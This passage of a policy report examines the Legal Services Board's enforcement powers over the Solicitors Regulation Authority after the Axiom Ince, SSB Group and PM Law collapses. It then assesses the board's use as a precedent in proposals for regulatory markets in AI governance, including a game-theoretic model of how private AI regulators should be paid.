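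Unlike an AI developer, the SRA has no shareholders to bear the loss from a fine. It could recover the money by raising solicitors' practising fees, as the Legal Services Board (LSB) acknowledged when it set the cap. Spread equally over the 176,972 practising solicitors, a £7.25 million fine would cost each of them about £41, though almost all of them would have had nothing to do with the failure. Solicitors and their firms also fund the Compensation Fund, which repays some clients who lose money through a solicitor's dishonesty and paid out £47.4 million in 2024–25. The LSB must approve the practising fee, so it might have to decide whether solicitors should pay a fine that it had imposed on their regulator.

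The SRA could instead pay the fine by spending less on regulation, but that would weaken protection for clients. The LSB has said that the SRA needs more investment in its systems and staff. A large fine seems unlikely to help with that, so fines make more sense as a punishment for defiance than as a remedy for a struggling regulator.

### Taking over a regulator's work

Under section 41, the LSB can give an intervention direction, which transfers one or more regulatory functions to the LSB or to someone it nominates. The basic test applies, and the LSB must also be satisfied that targets, directions, censure and fines could not deal with the problem adequately. It does not have to try each of them first.

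Once the direction is in force, the regulator must follow the instructions of whoever has taken over and give them all reasonable help. They can ask a judge or magistrate for a warrant to search the regulator's premises and take its records. The High Court can enforce these duties. The direction lasts until the LSB revokes it, and the regulator can apply to have it revoked.

An intervention direction can cover only part of a regulator's work. For example, the LSB could take over the SRA's supervision of firms that hold client money and leave the SRA in charge of exams and discipline. The LSB would almost certainly need to nominate someone else to do the work, because it has about 30 staff and the SRA employed the equivalent of 874 full-time staff in 2024–25. The nominee would need people who know how to supervise law firms, and many of those people already work for the SRA.

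### Cancelling a regulator's designation

The most severe measure is cancellation under section 45, which ends a body's status as an approved regulator for some or all reserved legal activities. Before recommending it to the Lord Chancellor, the LSB must conclude that none of its other powers, including intervention, would be adequate. The Lord Chancellor can refuse but must publish the reasons, and cannot cancel a designation under this section without the LSB's recommendation. If a body applies to give up its own designation, the LSB must recommend cancellation, provided the application is in order.

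The lawyers then need another regulator. The Lord Chancellor can arrange for them to transfer to another approved regulator, but the new regulator and each lawyer must consent. Or, on the LSB's recommendation, the Lord Chancellor can make the LSB itself an approved regulator. The LSB would then have to keep its regulatory work separate from its oversight work, and its oversight side would have to approve the rules its regulatory side wrote.

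These arrangements might work for the 689 costs lawyers. They would be much harder to use for solicitors, because the SRA covers around 90% of the regulated market and no other legal regulator is close to its size. The threat of cancellation is therefore least credible against the SRA, even though its failures can hurt the most people.

### Can the LSB replace a regulator?

A regulator that loses its functions to an intervention direction continues to exist and may get them back. Only the Lord Chancellor can cancel a regulator's designation, so the LSB cannot replace a failing regulator on its own. For solicitors, the designation at stake is the Law Society's.

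The LSB also cannot replace a regulator's board. In 2026 it said that it was disappointed by the leadership and accountability of the SRA's board, and noted that it had no power to decide who sat on that board. The Law Society is the SRA's sole company member, but under the LSB's rules the SRA appoints its own board, so no outside body can easily remove a weak one.

The Legal Services Board appears never to have used its three heaviest powers against an unwilling regulator. Its list of reviews and enforcement since 2021 includes targets, directions, a censure and undertakings, but no fine, takeover or cancellation. Its earlier investigations of the Bar Council and the Law Society ended in undertakings and a censure. It rarely uses even its milder formal powers together. In May 2026 it called the three measures then in force against the SRA "exceptional in the history of legal services regulation".

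The LSB mostly decides for itself whether to act, but ministers can force it to act on competition matters. If the competition authority reports that a regulator's rules restrict competition, and believes the LSB has not properly considered the report, the authority can take the matter to the Lord Chancellor. After seeking further advice, the Lord Chancellor can direct the LSB to act. This part of the Act has no similar procedure for cases where a regulator fails to protect clients' money and the LSB is slow to respond.

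## Has this oversight protected the public?

The failures of three law firms, Axiom Ince, SSB Group and PM Law, led to most of the LSB's recent action against the SRA. They are the best evidence on whether the system protects clients, because reviewers have since examined what the SRA knew and when. But they are also the system's worst cases, and they can't show how often oversight worked, because nobody commissions a review when the SRA stops a fraud early.

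### Axiom Ince

Solicitors often hold large sums for clients, such as the price of a house on the day of a sale, and must keep this money in a separate client account. Axiom Ince was an accumulator, a firm that grows quickly by buying other firms. Each purchase can bring in more client money and another set of records, which makes a shortfall harder to detect. In October 2023 the SRA shut the firm down after it emerged that more than £60 million of client money was missing.

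The LSB hired a law firm, Carson McDowell, to examine how the SRA had handled the case, and published the firm's report a year later. The Berkeley Partnership's *LSB Section 32 Directions* (2026), a later audit, summarises the main findings. The SRA had intelligence that Axiom had bought a succession of firms since September 2020, but it did not assess the risk until March 2023. It also had no consistent way of making firms report such purchases. Carson McDowell concluded that the SRA "did not act adequately, effectively and efficiently".

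The LSB responded to this report in May 2025 by issuing directions, which it had never done before. The directions covered the SRA's governance, its handling of risk, its authorisation of firms, client money, law firm mergers and the steps it takes before shutting a firm down.

### SSB Group

SSB Group ran no-win, no-fee claims, many of them for homeowners with badly installed cavity wall insulation. It collapsed in January 2024, and many clients who had expected to pay nothing received bills for their opponents' legal costs. The LSB's £100 million figure for Axiom Ince and PM Law excludes these clients' losses because it covers only missing client money.

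The LSB blamed regulatory failures at the SRA. In March 2026, more than two years (26 months) after the collapse, it publicly censured the SRA and made it set performance targets.

### PM Law

On 4 February 2026, eight months after the directions took effect, the SRA shut down eleven connected law practices known as the PM Law Group. The loss from the group was roughly £40 million, based on subtracting Axiom Ince's £60 million from the LSB's combined figure. The SRA then hired the law firm Jenner & Block to find out what its own staff had known. The firm's *Serious Event Review* (2026) found that the SRA had a great deal of information about the group, spread across teams and systems, and had never put it together.

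In March 2021 a former employee told the SRA that one of the group's firms had failed to return clients' money and had moved funds between unrelated cases. The SRA's anti-money-laundering team had other priorities and too few staff, and didn't ask for a forensic investigation of the firm's books until November 2022. An investigator visited in February 2023. A colleague who helped check the accounts noted £178,774 of unreconciled items and several adjustments with no clear explanation. Jenner & Block found no evidence that anyone had pursued these points with the firm. In April the SRA told the former employee that it had found no issues of concern.

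The group bought five more businesses between January 2023 and June 2024. In July 2024 SRA staff took its main firm, PM Law Limited, off their list of accumulators because one of the two purchases that had put it there was more than a year old. In August an SRA team visited the firm as part of a survey of randomly chosen firms. The team learned that the officer responsible for financial compliance was also the group's chief executive and had not read the SRA's guidance on reporting breaches, but still rated the firm "Good" on most measures. The same month, a separate SRA intelligence report rated the firm "High Risk".

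Reports about the group rose from about two a month in early 2024 to twelve in October. In November an investigation manager raised serious concerns about PM Law Limited. Most of the investigations department agreed that the firm was a serious risk, but a manager in the forensic team arranged a standard review instead of an urgent investigation, which delayed action by more than four months. Meanwhile, other staff treated the coming review as a reason not to pursue individual complaints. One wrote that "there is a pattern displayed", but that somebody was already going to look at the firm and this complaint was not serious enough by itself.

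The investigation ran from March to May 2025 and found "no concerns". The investigator confirmed the account balances with the bank but did not study the statements, and so missed a £2 million transfer through three accounts on 30 December 2024. Nobody had told the investigator about the 2023 inspection. The investigator also accepted explanations from the chief executive that appeared to contradict the group's own purchase agreements.

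In July 2025 the SRA received another report, about the finances of a sister firm, 3M Law. Staff saw the connection with the wider group and in September asked for an urgent investigation. The forensic team classed the case as high risk but not urgent, and did not assign an investigator until 30 January 2026. The group collapsed within days. No SRA board member or executive had known about the danger.

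Jenner & Block took instructions from an SRA steering group and interviewed only SRA employees, which makes its criticism of the SRA more credible. But it did not analyse the investigated group's finances in any depth, so it cannot say when the money went missing or how much a better investigation in 2023 or 2025 would have saved.

The dates also reflect badly on the LSB's efforts to change the SRA. The LSB published its review of Axiom Ince in October 2024, and within weeks the SRA decided that another fast-growing group of firms was not urgent. The directions came into force at about the time the flawed 2025 investigation ended, so they could not have improved it. But they had been in force for months when the request about 3M Law was waiting for an investigator.

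### What did the directions achieve?

In May 2026, the month of the deadline, the SRA invited bids for the independent audit that the directions required, and the LSB publicly pressed the SRA to deliver the report by the end of June. The Berkeley Partnership, a management consultancy, interviewed nine people and reviewed more than 150 documents. It found that the SRA had fully met 48 of the 60 steps in its action plan and partially met 5. The other 7 were not yet due.

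That is a respectable result, but the SRA wrote the plan, agreed the grading system with the auditors and commented on their draft. Many of the steps were also only preparatory. On mergers, for example, the SRA earned full marks for developing policy options, drafting rule changes and getting its board's approval to consult on them. It met five of the eight steps on mergers, yet firms still did not have to tell it before they bought another firm. The Berkeley Partnership called this notification requirement the most significant control, and pointed out that a firm could still complete a purchase without the SRA's knowledge. At Axiom Ince, the SRA had been slow to act on the warning sign of rapid purchases.

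The auditors recognised this problem and also judged whether the SRA had met the spirit of each direction. They found that the effect of the new procedures was "not yet fully evidenced", and thought 12 months was too short to show the full effect. They recommended that the SRA measure results, such as how early it spots a risk, as well as counting finished tasks.

The consultants had only two working days to compare their findings with Jenner & Block's. They concluded that the two reports were consistent, which is mostly true. Both found that the SRA needed to combine its information, investigate complex groups better and set clear rules for when staff must take a concern to senior managers.

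The reports are harder to reconcile on early intervention. The Berkeley Partnership graded all nine steps in this area as fully met and said that the SRA had "clearly improved its capacity to intervene early and proportionately". One of those steps was a new checklist for deciding whether to shut down a firm, which the SRA introduced in August 2025. The request to investigate 3M Law came the next month and made no progress until January 2026. Both accounts can be right, because a better checklist does not ensure that an investigator is available. But a client who read only the audit would have had too much confidence in the SRA.

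In September 2026 the Legal Services Board found too little evidence that the changes were consistently improving results for consumers. It kept the directions and existing targets in place and said it expected to add more targets "urgently". It also asked for a single plan covering all the SRA's reforms, and for more frequent independent checks on whether they were working. The LSB appears not to have set the extra targets by early December.

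### How long did it take?

The reviews make it possible to time each stage for two of the firms. The figures in brackets show the time since the previous stage.

| Stage | Axiom Ince | PM Law |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning sign | September 2020, when a run of purchases began | March 2021, when a former employee reported one of the firms |
| SRA first examines the risk | March 2023 (30 months) | February 2023 (23 months) |
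| SRA shuts the firm down | October 2023 (7 months) | February 2026 (36 months) |
| Independent review appears | October 2024 (12 months) | September 2026 (7 months) |
| LSB imposes directions or targets | May 2025 (7 months) | Announced in September 2026, apparently not yet in force |

For Axiom Ince, the whole sequence took 56 months. The firm closed after 37 months, so a faster response from the LSB after that could not have helped its clients. The LSB took the remaining 19 months to issue its directions. In that time the SRA made its poor decision of November 2024 and carried out most of its poor investigation of 2025, so a faster response might have helped PM Law's clients.

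The LSB was quicker to demand information, but it announced its demand about other higher-risk firms in May 2026, three months after PM Law closed. It could have made that demand without waiting for a collapse.

### Did the LSB act too late?

Lloyd's review of the LSB, *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review*, supports this reading. The LSB's regular performance assessments identified some weaknesses at the SRA, but the review found that they did not show how serious the problem was. Regulators and others told Lloyd that the assessments were too reactive and concerned with process. Some also thought that the LSB had moved abruptly from reassurance to its strongest measures, when earlier and more gradual pressure might have worked better.

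When the Legal Services Board (2026) responded to the review in July, its chair, Monisha Shah, accepted that the board shared responsibility for the system's failure to protect consumers.

The SRA's leaders could hardly have told the LSB about PM Law, because they did not know about it themselves. But the SRA's intelligence report had rated the firm "High Risk" in August 2024, and the LSB could have demanded to see reports of that kind. The LSB's staff was too small to investigate every firm in them, but it could have picked a few of the riskiest and asked the SRA what it had done about each. That would have tested the SRA's supervision more directly than another assessment of its procedures.

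### Would the failures have stayed hidden without it?

The LSB's strongest claim to have helped the public is that it exposed what had gone wrong. It commissioned the Axiom Ince review, and its directions led to the audit. Legal Futures' *Oversight regulator steps up pressure on SRA in wake of PM Law* reported that the SRA commissioned the PM Law review at the LSB's prompting. The collapses would have become public anyway because clients would have noticed that their money was missing, but the public probably would not have learned that the SRA had left bank statements unread and shelved requests. Without an overseer, the SRA would have had little reason to publish these failures, and the former employee who complained in 2021 had already been assured that nothing was wrong.

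This is a benefit, but so far it has come only after clients lost their money. Exposing a regulator's failures protects future clients if the regulator then changes, but the SRA repeated some of its mistakes. Legal Services Board staff compared the two cases and found similar weaknesses in how the SRA used intelligence, investigated complex finances and reported serious concerns to senior managers. The SRA had known about some of these weaknesses since 2023.

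### Can any regulator prevent every fraud?

This oversight has not protected the public, as Lloyd, the LSB and the SRA all accept in some form. Lloyd wrote that a zero-risk approach was neither feasible nor desirable, because rules strict enough to stop every failure would also stop useful new services and make lawyers more expensive. He wanted the government and the regulators to agree on how much risk the sector should tolerate. The SRA points out that most firms uphold high standards and that some of those responsible for the harm acted criminally. A determined fraudster can forge documents and lie to an inspector.

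These arguments are less persuasive because the SRA had several warnings about PM Law: a whistleblower, a high-risk rating, a rising number of complaints and an investigation manager asking for action. Better supervision might still have missed fraud at another firm, but the SRA had enough information to examine PM Law much more closely.

Stricter supervision also burdens law firms, which can push back against it. The SRA planned new rules for compliance officers, who are responsible for making sure their firm follows the rules and for reporting serious breaches. In September it put the changes on hold under pressure from solicitors (Rose, 2026, *SRA announces "pause" to compliance officer rule changes*). Small firms said the changes would put them out of business. An alliance representing them estimated that the changes would fall hardest on about 1,660 firms, including 431 run by a sole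 owner.

That objection is serious, because a town that loses its only solicitor is also harmed. But PM Law shows why the SRA cares about compliance officers, since one of the people meant to report the group's breaches was also running it. The SRA has to answer to both the LSB, which wants faster reform, and the profession, which wants a pause.

### Do two layers blur responsibility?

The direct cost of the second layer is small, as the LSB's annual budget is about 4% of the SRA's income. Solicitors will pay far more for the SRA's own reforms, which need an extra £25 million in 2026–27. The LSB approved the increase in practising fees and said it expected to require the SRA to show what the money had achieved.

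The delays and duplicated work are harder to measure. Some regulators told Lloyd that several LSB teams would review the same application for a rule change and send overlapping questions. Some of the SRA's unfinished steps under the directions were waiting for the LSB's approval. Careful approval may be worth the wait, but it meant that the SRA's compliance depended partly on the LSB.

Blurred responsibility seems to me the most damaging of these charges. After PM Law, the LSB criticised the SRA's board, Lloyd criticised the LSB, and MPs criticised the framework that Parliament had given both bodies. A client who lost a house deposit could reasonably blame the SRA, the LSB or Parliament. *Government backs "comprehensive review" of legal services regulation* (Rose, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Justice now accepts that the system's complexity "makes accountability for regulatory outcomes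 less clear".

### The SRA and the profession respond

The SRA accepted much of the criticism and said the PM Law review had "sharpened" the urgency of the remaining changes. In its draft strategy for 2027–30, in November 2026, it called its traditional approach "too reactive and narrow" to identify emerging risks early enough (Rose, 2026, *SRA sets out plan for "comprehensive regulatory supervision function"*). Under the plan, most firms would mainly supply routine data, while SRA supervisors would work closely with riskier firms on their finances and controls. The SRA would rely less on long investigations after something had gone wrong.

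The SRA is also changing its leadership. Anna Bradley, who chaired its board through all three failures, had refused calls to resign. Caroline Corby was due to succeed her on 23 November, according to Legal Futures' *Head of CPS and health regulator named new SRA chair* (2026). Corby has chaired the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees ten health and social care regulators, since 2021, so she knows what an overseer expects. The SRA's chief executive, Sarah Rapson, has been in the job for only about a year.

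Some solicitors doubt that new people will be enough. At the Law Society's annual meeting in October, small firms pressed for a vote of no confidence in the SRA's board (Rose, 2026, *Row over vote of no confidence in SRA to rumble on*). Jade Gani, who led the campaign, asked "Who guards the guards?" Others replied that Rapson was listening and that Corby deserved a chance. Linda Lee, a former Law Society president, said there had been "fresh start after fresh start" since 2007 without improvement. The chair ruled out a vote at the meeting because the campaigners had not given enough notice.

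The Law Society has asked for better oversight but has not called for the LSB's abolition. It said in March that the LSB should concentrate on its core role and the greatest risks (*Legal Services Board public bodies review*, 2026). It has been more cautious about wider reform. Its president, Brett Dixon, promised to work with the government so that the profession's voice was heard, but did not say whether he supported a comprehensive review.

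### Should Parliament replace the system?

The Law Gazette observed that calls to overhaul the 2007 Act are almost as old as the Act. The Competition and Markets Authority asked ministers in 2016 to review the framework and repeated the request in 2020. Professor Stephen Mayson's independent review, which reported in 2020, proposed a single regulator that would set its rules according to what a provider does and the risk to the client, with much less weight given to professional titles. A company that writes wills would face similar rules whether or not it employed solicitors.

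In November 2026, the House of Commons justice committee suggested a single regulator, which it thought might focus better on risks to consumers. According to Rose, the committee described the LSB as too "underpowered" to hold eight regulators to account. It also found that consumers struggle to tell whether a provider is regulated or where to complain. However, the committee had set out to study access to justice and did not investigate the SRA's supervision the way Jenner & Block did.

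Earlier in November, the Bar Council's chair, Kirsty Brimelow, had responded to the government's planned review by defending the existing regulators. She said the public has confidence in professional titles and warned against dispersing the expertise of specialist regulators such as the Bar Standards Board, Rose reported. CILEX, which represents legal executives, agreed with Lloyd that the current framework is no longer fit for purpose.

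A single regulator would remove some duplication and make it clearer who is to blame for failures. It might also protect people who use unregulated providers, whom the present system largely leaves out. But it would not by itself have saved PM Law's clients. The SRA was already the only regulator supervising the group, and the relevant information was scattered among its teams. A merged regulator could have the same problem on a larger scale. Without the LSB, Parliament would also need to give another body the job of commissioning a review when the regulator failed.

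The government has promised that its review will cover the structure of the system, the boundaries of regulation and the effect of AI. It has also set the principles that consumer protection must be central and that regulation must remain independent of government. *Government English law strategy highlights legal regulation review* (Rose, 2026) reports that on 2 December the government made the review a core commitment of its plan to promote English law. Even on Lloyd's timetable, which ministers have not fully accepted, a new system would not begin until the next Parliament. Until then, clients depend on the SRA's own reforms. Several of these rely on a data programme that will not be fully working until 2027, and the SRA hopes to have its new supervision system in place by 2030.

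## How did the Legal Services Board become a model for governing AI?

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) brought the LSB into the debate about AI by presenting the regulation of English lawyers as a promising example of a new way to govern the technology. The paper was first released in December 2019, when Jack Clark worked at OpenAI and Gillian Hadfield held posts at OpenAI, the University of Toronto and two research institutes. Their later work on the same proposal leaves out the LSB, so its status as a model for AI comes mainly from one section of that paper.

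### What is a regulatory market?

Clark and Hadfield doubted that governments could write detailed rules for AI fast enough, or pay for the research needed to write them well. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in its 2017 financial year, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. But they thought self-regulation left too much power with companies that had a conflict of interest. They proposed that governments should decide what regulation had to achieve and private firms should develop the methods for achieving it.

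A regulatory market has three kinds of participant:

- Governments set the required outcomes, license private regulators and check their results.
- Private regulators, which can be businesses or non-profits, devise rules, tests and monitoring tools and sell them as a service.
- Target companies, which build or use AI, must hire a licensed regulator and meet its requirements, but can choose which one to hire.

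Suppose a government wants safer self-driving cars. It might set a maximum accident rate and invite organisations to apply for licences to regulate car makers. One applicant might propose to collect data from every car and use machine learning to spot risky driving, while another might prefer to test the software before each release. The government would license both if satisfied that each method would keep accidents below the maximum. Every car maker would then have to sign up with one of these regulators, which could fine clients that broke its rules. The government would keep tracking accidents among each regulator's clients, and could suspend or revoke the regulator's licence if there were too many.

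Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but, in theory, not on leniency, because all of them would have to meet the government's target. A car maker could leave an expensive regulator for one that met the target more cheaply, which would give regulators a reason to invest in better methods. Clark and Hadfield also thought the government's job might become easier, since it would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

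They acknowledged some serious risks. A regulator that needs customers may help them cheat. Competition may also fail to develop if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. Very few companies can build the most advanced models, so this second risk is greatest for the systems that worry people most.

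Clark and Hadfield suggested that OpenAI's own safety and policy team could become a start-up and sell its tools to AI companies. Their proposal would have required those companies by law to buy from some provider, so it could have created customers for their colleagues. It would also have subjected OpenAI to compulsory regulation.

### Why did they choose lawyers?

Clark and Hadfield compared their proposal with four existing arrangements, two of which had failed badly. US financial rules relied on a few private credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to mortgage investments that collapsed in 2008. A 2006 law barred the US financial regulator from interfering with how the agencies reached their ratings. In aviation, the US regulator let Boeing manage the staff who checked its aircraft, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

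One of the two more hopeful examples was a scheme in which five countries accept a single safety audit of a medical device manufacturer from an approved private auditor. The number of manufacturers taking part grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. The other example was the LSB. Clark and Hadfield wrote that the English system "tracks all of the features of our regulatory market proposal". The table compares the two.

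| Question | Regulatory market for AI | Legal services in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aims? | The government, as measurable targets or broad principles | Parliament, as broad principles |
| Who oversees the regulators? | A government body that licenses them and audits their results | The LSB, which approves changes to their rules and assesses their performance |
| Who needs a regulator? | Every company the law covers | Anyone who does reserved legal work, unless exempt |
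| Can they choose which one? | Yes, and switching should be easy | Rarely, because it depends on their profession |
| How can a regulator lose its position? | The government revokes its licence | The Lord Chancellor cancels its designation on the LSB's recommendation |

The two systems share a basic structure, in which a public body holds other regulators to aims that politicians have set. But Clark and Hadfield wanted governments to judge results and leave the methods to the regulators. The LSB is a poor example of licensing by outcome because, although it assesses results, it also has to approve changes to the regulators' rules. A legal regulator with an unusual idea must therefore persuade the LSB before trying it.

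Clark and Hadfield also made the Act sound more like a licensing market than it is. They wrote that the LSB approves bodies that apply to regulate lawyers, but Parliament named the established professional bodies in the Act itself, so these bodies never had to show what their methods would achieve to win a licence. They called the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) an approved regulator, but the Law Society holds that status.

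### Why was there so little competition between regulators?

Clark and Hadfield reported mixed results from the English reforms. New kinds of legal business had won about a third of the market within three to six years of the new system taking effect. Citing LSB research from 2015, they added that these businesses were more innovative and had more satisfied customers. But the nine regulators in place in 2019 still regulated largely as they had before the Act.

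The paper attributes this to how the system began. The system inherited its regulators from the old professions, and each one regulates people who hold a particular title, such as solicitor or barrister. A barrister who prefers the SRA's approach must first qualify as a solicitor, which takes so much time and money that the Bar Standards Board faces no realistic threat of barristers leaving. Regulators in this position have little to lose by carrying on as before.

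Law firms and other businesses can change regulator more easily than individuals can. But Clark and Hadfield noted that businesses entered this part of the system only in 2012, had a choice of licensing bodies only after 2017, and still made up only about 10% of the market in 2019. Clark and Hadfield did not reconcile the 10% figure with the one-third share for new kinds of business, which may cover a wider group.

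They concluded that each private regulator's market must be "contestable", meaning that a rival could realistically take its customers. They argued that the designers of the English system would probably have noticed the cost of switching, and could have fixed it "relatively easily", if they had set out to create competing regulators.

The diagnosis is persuasive, but the remedy looks harder than they suggested. Parliament could let any approved regulator take on any qualified lawyer, whatever their title. Lawyers could then leave a regulator for being strict just as easily as for being slow or wasteful. PM Law, for example, would have had good reason to choose a regulator that did not check bank statements closely.

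In a well-run regulatory market, the government would notice that a regulator was failing and revoke its licence. The LSB did nothing comparable, because the clearest evidence of the SRA's weaknesses came only after law firms had collapsed. Letting companies switch regulators easily is therefore safe only if the overseer can measure how well each regulator protects the public.

Clark and Hadfield similarly warned, drawing on the example of credit rating agencies, that private regulators without strong oversight may compete by lowering their standards. After errors damaged its reputation, the agency Standard & Poor's recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

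### Was the LSB designed to make regulators compete?

Clementi designed the LSB mainly to stop professional bodies from mixing regulation with the promotion of their members' interests, whereas a regulatory market is meant to make regulators compete for customers. The paper blurs this difference. It first says that the 2007 Act created competing regulators and so tackled regulatory capture, the tendency of regulators to serve those they regulate. It then concedes that England has several legal regulators only because it had several legal professions, each of which used to regulate itself.

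The reformers wanted competition mainly between lawyers, so that a client buying a house, for example, could choose between a solicitor and a licensed conveyancer. Clementi also wanted regulators to be free to experiment with their rules, but that does not require letting lawyers choose their regulator.

Separation and competition can even conflict. When CILEX tried to move its members to the SRA, it was doing roughly what customers in a regulatory market are supposed to do, but the same freedom could let a professional body punish a strict regulator. The plan's failure also suggests that switching regulators is very hard, even for a professional body acting for all its members.

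The English system also fails one of the paper's own tests. Clark and Hadfield observed that US finance relied so heavily on the rating agencies that no one believed the government would withdraw their approval. They concluded that a government must be able to act on its threats, and suggested limiting each regulator's share of the market if necessary. The solicitors' regulator is so large that the threat to remove it is hardly more believable, but Clark and Hadfield did not apply this test to it.

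The LSB is also a weak precedent for their hope that private regulators would work across borders, because it oversees regulators in only one jurisdiction. They imagined a single firm holding licences from many governments, each with its own targets, so that an AI company would not need a different regulator in every country. The medical device scheme was a much better precedent for this part of the plan.

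The LSB is still useful evidence of how a public body can supervise other regulators, and of how it can fail to. But it provides very little evidence about whether competition would improve AI regulators, and England will provide even less if Parliament replaces the existing legal regulators with a single one.

### What happened to the example?

The proposal has outlasted the comparison with lawyers, and some recent bills that would license private verifiers of AI resemble it. Hadfield and Clark published a much revised version, *Regulatory Markets* (2026), in the law journal *Jurimetrics*. By then Hadfield was at Johns Hopkins University and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Clark was at Anthropic, which he had co-founded and which the proposal would regulate.

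The new version bases its argument on two weaknesses in current AI regulation. Hadfield and Clark call the first a "technical deficit", meaning that the rules do not specify in enough detail how companies' systems must perform. They contrast this with Canada's rules for soft toys, under which a toy fails if its fabric catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. AI developers have no comparable test for whether a system is fair or robust enough. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to set objectives such as fairness but lets the company decide what those objectives mean.

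The "democratic deficit" arises when governments ask industry to fill in the missing detail. Some of this detail involves value judgements, such as which statistical measure of racial bias should count. Engineers at the companies that will use the standards draft much of the text, and the public can't easily see the result. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had produced by summer 2022, under a licence that barred them from sharing the documents.

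Safety frameworks can have both problems, because a developer may have to invent its own test for biological weapons risk and also decides how much risk the public should bear.

Hadfield and Clark used this same risk to show how a regulatory market could work. A government would announce a date by which developers of the most advanced models must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which tries to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. An expert group would grant a licence only if the company's tests could give high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. At first the experts would have to judge what "high confidence" meant, and they would add more specific requirements as they learned from the companies' work.

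This version omits the LSB, and Hadfield and Clark do not explain why. It also drops the other promising example, the successful medical device scheme. It keeps the two examples of failure, the rating agencies and Boeing, as warnings, with footnotes that refer readers to the 2019 paper for details. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their proposal goes beyond existing models and would require countries to bet on a new approach.

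Hadfield (2026) uses a different comparison in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, an article written for the journal *PNAS*. The article sets out regulatory markets alongside two proposals for registering AI models and AI agents. The nearest existing scheme in the article is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US securities firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and must approve its rules.

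Hadfield writes that this oversight distinguishes FINRA from other professional bodies, "such as those regulating lawyers and doctors". The bodies under the LSB are a clear exception, as Hadfield's earlier paper with Clark describes. The LSB's power to approve rules makes it quite similar to the US agency.

FINRA is no better an example of competition than the LSB. Hadfield notes that it has a monopoly over the firms it regulates and that the government does not oversee it by outcome. Some critics also think it has become too much like a government body to offer the benefits of a private one. Hadfield therefore presents competition as the new element. Several licensed regulators would compete for customers, and any that failed to meet the government's goals could lose its licence and all its customers. Hadfield thinks this means private regulators would probably be no easier to capture than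 public ones, and perhaps harder. Neither the LSB nor FINRA is a test of this, because the largest regulator under the LSB has never faced such a threat and FINRA has no rival.

### Would private regulators look hard enough for danger?

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) had no real regulatory market to study, so in *Both Eyes Open* they used a mathematical model to examine how private regulators might behave. They built on Clark and Hadfield's proposal but did not mention the LSB. All three were at Teesside University, and the paper lists no affiliation with an AI company.

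In the model, AI companies race to release a new system. A company that skips safety work moves faster and is more likely to win, but it risks a disaster. Each company has a private regulator, which first decides whether to invest in good testing. A regulator that invests can catch an unsafe company and slow it down. In the main results, the chance of catching the company is set at 60%, and a caught company moves at half the speed of a safe one. A regulator that doesn't invest saves money but catches no unsafe companies.

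The model contains 50 regulators and 50 companies. The companies can see how much effort their regulator is making. Some always work safely, some never do, and others do so only when they have a careful regulator. Both companies and regulators occasionally try a new strategy, but otherwise tend to copy whoever is doing best. Bova and colleagues were most interested in the "dilemma zone", where society would be better off if companies worked safely but racing makes it profitable not to.

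"Both Eyes Open: Vigilant Incentives Help Regulatory Markets Improve AI Safety" compares two ways for a government to pay regulators. A "bounty incentive" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour.

Bounties sound efficient, because the government pays only for results. The trouble is that companies start to behave when they see a careful regulator, which then has nobody to catch. Suppose good testing costs a regulator 1 unit of profit and the government's payment is 1.2 units, as in the main results. If companies work safely only under a careful regulator, the regulator's profits are:

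| Payment scheme | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

With bounties, the careful regulator pays for its tests and earns nothing, so it would do better to stop testing. With vigilant payments, the careful regulator keeps the 1.2 units and makes a small profit. The careless regulator loses its payment because its clients behave unsafely and it doesn't notice.

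More generally, a regulator profits from careful testing under the vigilant scheme if g(1 − p²) > c, where g is the government's payment, c is the extra cost of careful testing, and p is the chance that a careless regulator catches an unsafe company anyway. If a careless regulator never catches an unsafe company, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of careful testing.

The simulations gave similar results. With bounties, regulators stopped investing and companies behaved as if there were no regulatory market. With vigilant payments, many regulators in the dilemma zone invested in good testing and more companies worked safely. The improvement was incomplete because regulators sometimes became complacent once their companies were reliably safe, and unsafe behaviour could then return.

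Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government that regulated AI companies directly. They assumed the government would always test carefully and be as good at catching unsafe companies as the best private regulators. Unlike the market, direct regulation eliminated unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone. But the government also slowed companies down when the risk was low and society would have gained from faster progress. Private regulators tended to give up in those cases, because they could not deter the companies and would lose their payment. Bova and colleagues preferred the market for this reason.

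That preference depends on how much harm an AI disaster would do to people outside the industry. When Bova and colleagues added large harms of this kind to the model, excessive regulation was no longer an important concern. This would weaken the case for choosing a market over direct regulation, at least for the most dangerous systems.

The model also leaves out the problem Clark and Hadfield found in England, because it matches companies with regulators and a company cannot leave a strict regulator for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues expected that companies might well pay more to a regulator likely to judge them favourably, but they did not model collusion or capture. Their results are about how a government should pay regulators and don't show whether competition for clients would make them better or worse.

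Under the vigilant scheme, however, a government could penalise a regulator financially just for missing warning signs, which the LSB cannot do. That seems a better way to reward careful supervision.

To use vigilant payments, though, the government must find out what the regulators have missed, and the LSB did this too late in the case of PM Law. In AI, officials would have to identify dangerous models that a private regulator had approved, preferably before they harmed anyone. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need to monitor AI companies independently, and Hadfield and Clark say it would need more technical experts of its own. A regulatory market would therefore reduce the government's need for expertise but not eliminate it.

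## Who writes, applies and checks a developer's safety framework today?

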